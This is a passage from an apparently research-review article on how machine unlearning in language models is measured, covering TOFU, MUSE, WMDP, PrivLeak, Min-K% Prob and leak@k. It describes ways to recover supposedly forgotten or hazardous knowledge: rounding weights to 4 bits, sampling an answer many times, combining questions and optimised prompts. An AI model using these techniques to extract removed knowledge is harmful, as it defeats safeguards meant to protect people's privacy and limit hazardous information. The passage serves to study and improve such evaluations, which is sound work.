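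This happens because 4-bit rounding allows each weight only 16 values. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the largest weight is 200 and the permitted values are 25 apart, so a weight of zero has to move by 12.5 before its rounded value changes. At 8 bits, a move of 0.78 is enough. Unlearning methods change the weights very little, to protect utility. MUSE's learning rate, for example, is 0.00001, a thirtieth of the peak rate used to train Llama-3-8B. Most weights therefore round to the same value as they would without unlearning.

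Zhang and colleagues report that methods with some protection for utility kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to remove, and 83% after 4-bit rounding. These shares need to be compared with a retrained model's. In their leading example, gradient ascent with the penalty on the books, the share rises from 13% to 89%. Those figures match the method's verbatim scores divided by the original model's at the same precision. Calculated the same way, a retrained model's share at 4 bits is 16% on the books, so the recovery there is real and large. On the news its share is 54%, although it never saw the articles, so a high percentage there is weaker evidence. PrivLeak makes the news result convincing, because the retrained model stays at −2.2 after rounding while the others fall to about −99.

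PrivLeak can also improve as memorization returns. For gradient ascent with retain training on the books, rounding the model's weights raised verbatim memorization from 0 to 17.9 and knowledge memorization from 2.9 to 33.7, while PrivLeak improved from −56.5 to −35.2. The books are a harder case for PrivLeak in general. The original model recites them almost perfectly, with a verbatim score of 99.8, but its PrivLeak is only −57.5.

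As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues applied a higher learning rate only to the parts of the network most involved in the forget set. Combined with gradient ascent and retain training, this kept the books' verbatim score at 0 and PrivLeak near −6 even when the model was quantized to 4 bits. But accuracy on a truthfulness test fell from 33.6% to almost nothing, and the score on a trivia test fell from 9.1 to 0.

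### Can Min-K% Prob detect training data?

Several papers from 2024 argue that membership inference on language models works much less well than its published results suggest. The original evidence for Min-K% Prob came from comparing Wikipedia articles written before 2023, which were in the training data, with articles written after, which could not be. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024), whose first author also led TOFU, repeated the test on the Pythia models, whose training and validation texts are public. (Its AUC runs in the usual direction, so higher means "more likely trained on".) On the old comparison, the AUC was near 0.7. When both sets came from the same collection of Wikipedia texts, it was near 0.5, no better than guessing. The AUC was again 0.7 when the paper compared older and newer articles, none of which the models had trained on, so the method had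 detected the age of the articles. Across random subsets of the training and validation data, the AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7.

Other researchers found the same flaw without querying a language model. *SoK* (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts and found strong differences between "trained on" and "unseen" texts in all six datasets it examined. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) adds that two sets that look alike on average can still differ in their unusual items, which an attacker can exploit. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that there may often be little to detect, since a large model is typically trained on each text only once, among an enormous number of others.

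MUSE handles part of this problem well. Its news articles come from one source and Shi and colleagues split them at random, so the forget and holdout sets should not differ in date or style. If they do differ, the difference will affect the retrained model's AUC, which PrivLeak uses as its baseline instead of 0.5. The models also trained on each article five times, and before unlearning the attack separates the two sets almost perfectly. So when PrivLeak on the news is near −100, the model almost certainly still retains information from the articles. This doesn't make the method reliable for texts that a model trained on once, years ago, among trillions of tokens.

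Calibration against the retrained model leaves other problems. Shi and colleagues do not describe a random split for the books. Dividing by the retrained model's AUC also makes PrivLeak's scale depend on that AUC. With an AUC of 0.47, PrivLeak can rise to 113, but with an AUC of 0.8 it could not exceed 25, however badly a method over-unlearned. Like forget quality, PrivLeak requires a retrained model.

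PrivLeak is also imprecise. Shi and colleagues give confidence intervals for their ROUGE scores but not for PrivLeak. With 100 forget texts and 100 holdout texts, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, or almost 9 points of PrivLeak. That is wider than the margin of 5 points on either side of zero. Some of this error cancels because both models score the same texts, but published PrivLeak scores still differ. For plain gradient ascent on the news, the score is 5.2 in MUSE, 40.4 in Zhang and colleagues' study, and 20.1 in two papers from 2026. All four report verbatim, knowledge and utility scores of zero for this method.

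PrivLeak can be perfect even when every forget article is exposed. Suppose 53% of the forget articles look more familiar than any holdout article, and the other 47% look stranger than any. The AUC is then 0.47 and PrivLeak is zero, although an attacker with two cut-offs could identify every forget article. The item-by-item attacks of Google's challenge and of Hayes and colleagues are better suited to such cases. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* adds that attacks often do worse on small random subsets, probably because these contain mostly items that are hard to identify, so a weak result on a small forget set can hide a few exposed items. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) objects more generally that an AUC measures how well two sets of texts separate, not whether the knowledge has gone. It also objects that Min-K% Prob becomes unstable when unlearning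 makes all of a model's probabilities collapse.

### Newer methods

Some 2026 methods bring PrivLeak close to zero without ruining the model. In *GROM*, Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026) calculate a single change to selected weights, without further training. On the books, PrivLeak is −0.22 and utility is 65.6, close to the original model's 67.0, though knowledge memorization is 36.9, compared with 28.9 for the retrained model. On the news, PrivLeak is −3.80, but utility falls from 54.3 to 26.4. They also repeated the quantization test on the news, rounding the models to 4 bits. PrivLeak went from 72.9 to −99.8 for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, and from −3.8 to 0.5 for GROM, whose verbatim score did not rise.

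Their overall score for MUSE is half utility and half the average of the three forgetting measures, where less memorization always counts as better. Plain gradient ascent therefore scores 46.6 on the news data despite having zero utility, while the original model scores 40.5 and NPO scores 40.7.

*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports the same trade-off on the news. Its addition to existing methods reduces leakage on average, but the retain score on the news falls from 0.569 to 0.380. The paper attributes this to the names, phrasing and themes that the forget and retain sets share, which lead the method to suppress correct answers about retained articles too.

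In *EvoMU*, Batorski and Swoboda (2026) used a small language model to write candidate training objectives for unlearning, tested 65 per run and kept those with the best benchmark scores. They scored the results with *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna and colleagues, 2025), shared software that runs TOFU, MUSE and other tests. An objective that did well on TOFU left PrivLeak at −99.8 when they applied it unchanged to MUSE's news articles. The model trained with the objective they found for those articles passes, with a PrivLeak of 4.38, a verbatim score slightly below the retrained model's and a utility of 48.0. But its knowledge score is 51.2, compared with 33.3 for the retrained model and 62.9 for the original. By MUSE's privacy measure, an outsider can barely tell that this model trained on the articles, yet it keeps about 60% of the original's advantage over the retrained model in answering questions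 about them.

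## Do models that score well still hold the information?

Some criticisms apply to almost any test that asks a model a fixed list of questions. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) make several in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% used separate sets of questions about what a model should forget and what it should keep. They then changed the questions slightly, in ways an ordinary user might without trying to trick the model.

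### Changing the questions

Each question in TOFU concerns one author. Thaker and colleagues combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. In one example, they asked who was born in Astana on a certain day in 1952 and who was born in Accra on a certain day in 1953. A model retrained without data on the first author gave a vague answer about that author and named the second correctly. A model trained to prefer refusals answered neither question. ECO, which uses a classifier to catch questions about forgotten authors, did not flag the combined prompt, and the model named both people.

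That ECO answer is a single example. Across the 10% task, ECO too usually refused both questions. Both methods scored much lower on retained authors when the prompt also asked about a forgotten author. Plain gradient ascent started with lower scores, but they hardly changed. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that the models became less useful. TOFU's model utility score misses this loss because it never combines questions about retained and forgotten authors in one prompt.

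The same thing happened on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in harmless questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. The original model generally did better with this change. After unlearning with RMU, accuracy fell by 28%, to roughly the level of guessing.

Another of their examples involves no unlearning. Every question-answer pair in TOFU names its author, so they wrote a filter that searches the question and the model's answer for the full name of anyone in the forget set and returns a fixed apology if it finds one. The filter blocked every forget question on the 1% and 5% tasks and 99.7% on the 10% task, where one pair contained only a surname. It let through every correct answer about the retained authors. The filter left the model unchanged, so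 anyone with a copy of the weights could still get all the answers.

This is a stronger objection to papers that measure forgetting by refusals than to TOFU's own score. The filter gives every answer containing a forgotten name a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined, and Thaker and colleagues acknowledge that a retrained model would not give a fixed apology. They also say filters can be extremely effective in practice, possibly more so than methods that change the weights, and they do not want benchmarks to rule them out. They worry that researchers will design filters around the test questions. On WMDP, an early version of ECO's classifier relied on the word "college" in a heading that the test software added to harmless questions. Without the heading, it was right 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

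The WMDP paper warns that relying on its benchmark alone may give "a false sense of model safety after unlearning". "Who's Harry Potter" acknowledges that unusual ways of extracting information might still work, and Maini and colleagues wrote that TOFU does not cover every scenario. Thaker and colleagues found that most papers using these benchmarks ignore the warnings, and they cite four that relied on WMDP alone.

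Other researchers have tested models on material further from the original questions. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) generated text that was related to the forget set but worded differently. In 61.1% of their test cases, the usual measures gave clearly different results for the forget set and the related text, mostly showing less forgetting on the related text. For example, a model may seem to have forgotten a novel but still do well on fan fiction about it. In *The Unlearning Mirage*, Shah (2025) found that unlearning is brittle when a question requires combining several facts, because the model tends to reach the answer through internal pathways that unlearning left intact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) extends this kind of test to more varied forms of reasoning.

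### Asking more than once

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and most chatbots pick one at random according to these probabilities. Benchmarks usually take the most likely token at every step instead, a method called greedy decoding, because it makes results repeatable. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) examined what greedy decoding can hide.

Suppose that unlearning leaves the right answer to a question with a 2% chance and makes a wrong answer the most likely one. The greedy answer is always wrong, so the model appears to have forgotten. But someone who asks ten times has an 18% chance of seeing the right answer at least once, and someone who asks 128 times has a 92% chance. If S₁ to S_k are the scores of k random answers to a question, from 0 for revealing nothing to 1 for revealing everything, then

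leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

averaged over all the questions. On TOFU, a second model judges whether each answer implies the true one, so every score is 0 or 1. To get a steadier estimate, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw 200 answers and average over all possible groups of k. If c of the 200 reveal the information, the estimate is 1 − C(200−c, k)/C(200, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A single revealing answer among the 200 gives a leak@128 of 0.64. That makes the measure good at finding rare leaks, but one lucky guess, or one mistake by the judge, has the same effect.

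The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on TOFU's 10% task. BLUR-NPO and LoUK are newer methods, and RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 |
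| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

The retrained model has never seen these authors, yet it "leaks" 62% of the time when given 128 attempts, so the other models' figures should be compared with the retrained model's. NPO keeps 31% of the original model's advantage over the retrained model with one answer per question and 47% with 128, so repeated sampling does expose knowledge that a single answer doesn't show. However, BLUR-NPO and LoUK stay below the retrained model throughout, which is hard to reconcile with Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail.

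RULE repeatedly samples answers from the model and adds the most revealing ones to the forget set. Its score of 0.041 is excellent if the aim is to stop the model from ever giving the answer, but far too low if the aim is to resemble a model that never saw the data.

On MUSE's news questions, NPO's ROUGE recall score rises from 0.23 when the model gives one answer to 0.94 when it gives 128, close to the original model's 0.97. Here too, some of the rise may come from guessing. For example, one question asks which number replaced 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. The retrained model also produced the right number, 669, in the most revealing of its 64 attempts.

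The risk depends on how the model chooses its words. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens, up to a chosen total probability called top-p. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU hardly grew as the number of answers increased. A company can enforce such a setting on its own servers, but not once it has released the weights. The criticism of greedy decoding applies mainly to the ROUGE scores, including both of MUSE's memory scores, because TOFU's truth ratio and MUSE's PrivLeak already use probabilities.

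### Testing the scores themselves

Three of TOFU's five authors, Maini, Lipton and Kolter, co-wrote *OpenUnlearning* with Dorna and others. The paper provides software to run the measures and also examines the scores. Dorna and colleagues rated 12 measures on models whose knowledge they controlled. They taught 30 models the facts about 20 of TOFU's invented authors, using the original questions and answers, paraphrases or biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts, some of them on wrong answers or biographies of celebrities instead. A measure's "faithfulness" is its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen model that was taught the facts scores higher than one that was not.

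They then tested the measures' robustness on a pool of about 400 unlearned models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the measure did not class as unlearned. In one test they rounded the models' weights to 4 bits. This adds no knowledge, so a measure gets a lower mark if its score rises afterwards. The mark is the score before rounding divided by the score after, up to a maximum of 1. If a memory score rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the mark is 0.6. They also gave unlearned and retrained models the same short period of further training. If the unlearned models' scores recover faster than the retrained models' scores rise, the measure probably missed some remaining knowledge.

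| Measure | Faithfulness | Rounding | Further training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, the best metric overall, is the share of an answer that the model can complete on its own. If the model must be given the first three tokens of a ten-token answer to get the rest right, it scores 0.7. ROUGE separates the two groups less well, partly because an answer can match the wording of the reference and still get the fact wrong.

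The truth ratio in this table is not quite TOFU's. Dorna and colleagues redefined it as

P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong)),

where "right" is a paraphrased correct answer and "wrong" is an incorrect one of similar form. A model that gives them 0.60 and 0.15 scores 0.8, and a model that gives them 0.30 and 0.27 scores 0.53. A higher score now means more knowledge, whereas in TOFU's original formula it means less. Forget quality, the p-value that TOFU calculates from truth ratios, is not among the 12 measures, so the 0.95 does not vindicate it. Dorna and colleagues also paraphrased the questions, because TOFU tests models on the same questions it trains them on, which can inflate the scores.

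All 60 models behind the faithfulness ratings came from ordinary training and none had gone through unlearning, so the ratings don't show how well a measure works on a model that produces gibberish. Dorna and colleagues treat the low mark for Min-K% Prob, on which PrivLeak depends, as a reason not to rely on membership inference alone. But the mark may not reflect a flaw in the measure, because rounding changes the model as well as the score. If rounding makes hidden knowledge accessible again, a measure that describes the model's outputs correctly before and after will also change.

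Dorna and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU and found that the ranking depended heavily on how they combined the scores. They gave each method one score for forgetting, one for privacy and one for utility, and took the harmonic mean. SimNPO came first with 0.53, RMU second with 0.52, and gradient ascent with retain training last with 0.009, because its privacy score was only 0.003. With an ordinary average of the same three scores, gradient ascent with retain training moves from last to second and RMU drops to fourth. The retrained model gets only 0.58 by the harmonic mean, because a model can raise its forgetting score by knowing less than a retrained model does. Dorna and colleagues leave open which way of ranking is best. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since applied the tests of faithfulness and robustness to measures for models that handle images as well as text.

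### Tests that teach the answers

Feng and Schwarzschild, TOFU's other two authors, joined Kolter and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere in a critique that partly supports the opposite conclusion. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines tests that try to recover forgotten knowledge, either by training the model a little more or by searching for a prompt that elicits it. These tests have often succeeded, leading researchers to conclude that unlearning is shallow. Feng and colleagues object that the tests themselves may have supplied the knowledge.

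Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on up to 500 of them. Its accuracy rose significantly on held-out questions about other invented people. The model could not have remembered those answers, so it must have learned patterns that run through the whole dataset. An unlearned model that gets further training on the retain set could improve on the forget set in the same way, and a tester would wrongly conclude that it had kept the information. Feng and colleagues attribute the improvement to correlations in TOFU, but some of the patterns may instead come from the multiple-choice format, such as the way the wrong options are worded.

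Their argument about prompts starts with a count of bits. Other researchers had earlier used an automated search to find a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Each token is one of about 32,000, so the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or roughly 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain the answers.

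A prompt's capacity to carry information does not prove that it supplied the answers, since the search had used fewer than ten of the questions. To test this, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a model on the test until it had memorised the answers. They then used the copy to find a prompt and gave that prompt to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. A prompt can evidently carry help from one model to another, although prompts do not usually come from a model that has seen the answers.

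The format of the test also made a large difference. The optimised prompt restored almost all the original accuracy when the researchers scored the most probable answer letter, but helped little when the model had to write the answer out. Feng and colleagues recommend tests that add as little information as possible and resemble how people will use the model.

One safeguard is to give a retrained model the same treatment. If it improves as much as the unlearned model, the improvement came from the test itself. Only extra improvement in the unlearned model is evidence of remaining knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* makes this comparison in its further-training test. Feng and colleagues' results are therefore not a defense of methods whose models recover the information much faster than a retrained model learns it, or recover it after quantization, which involves no training and no special prompt.

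### Matching, withholding or removing

Much of the disagreement over these results comes from different ideas of success. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No hold that an unlearned model should match a retrained one even in the skills it gained from the forget set. They imagine a company that trains a model, without permission, on another model's worked solutions to mathematical problems, which makes it better at mathematics in general. If the company later makes the model refuse to reproduce those solutions, it keeps the improvement, which a model retrained without them would lack. They therefore approve of TOFU's comparison with a retrained model but criticise later papers that drop it and only count wrong answers. They also point out that MUSE uses the retrained model for its privacy score but treats lower as better for its two memory scores.

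Many companies only need to stop users from getting the information. Yoon and colleagues agree that this aim is worthwhile and often sufficient, but they would call it suppression or refusal, not unlearning. TOFU's name filter achieves it almost perfectly, but a retrained model may not. If a person's birthplace appears both in the document they want removed and in a newspaper article that stays in the training data, the retrained model can still give the birthplace. Yoon and colleagues support this point by citing, among other work, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Triantafillou, Kairouz and Hayes from the Google challenge and Huang from MUSE, among others.

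A stricter test is whether the information is gone from the weights. A filter fails this test, and so does a method whose effect disappears when someone rounds the weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten information still leaks from models' internal states, and proposes a training method aimed at those states. The retrained model in the birthplace example would also fail, because its weights hold the fact from the newspaper article. Removing a document's influence is a different task from removing a fact, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the other.

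Thaker and colleagues suggest that researchers state whom they are defending against, including whether that person can download the weights, how many questions they can ask, and whether they can compare the model with an earlier version. That would settle many of the disputes in practice. Leak@128 matters if a stranger can ask the same question 128 times, and quantization matters if outsiders can obtain the weights or the company plans to round them.

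### Data added by fine-tuning

The three aims conflict less in TOFU than they would in practice, because the invented authors appear nowhere outside the dataset. Thaker and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on data added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU and MUSE, because retraining is then possible, but this choice limits what researchers can conclude from the results.

Fine-tuning adds a small, self-contained body of text at the end of training and repeats it several times. A fact learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large part of the web, may come from hundreds of documents in different wordings, and other knowledge in the model may depend on it. Often nobody can list all those documents, let alone retrain the model without them. Facts from fine-tuning might be easier to remove because they are recent and self-contained, or harder because the model has practically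 memorised them. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that these set-ups may not reflect how models really learn and unlearn. Passing TOFU or MUSE therefore shows that a method can deal with a recent addition to a model, but whether it passes or fails, the method might behave differently on facts from pretraining.
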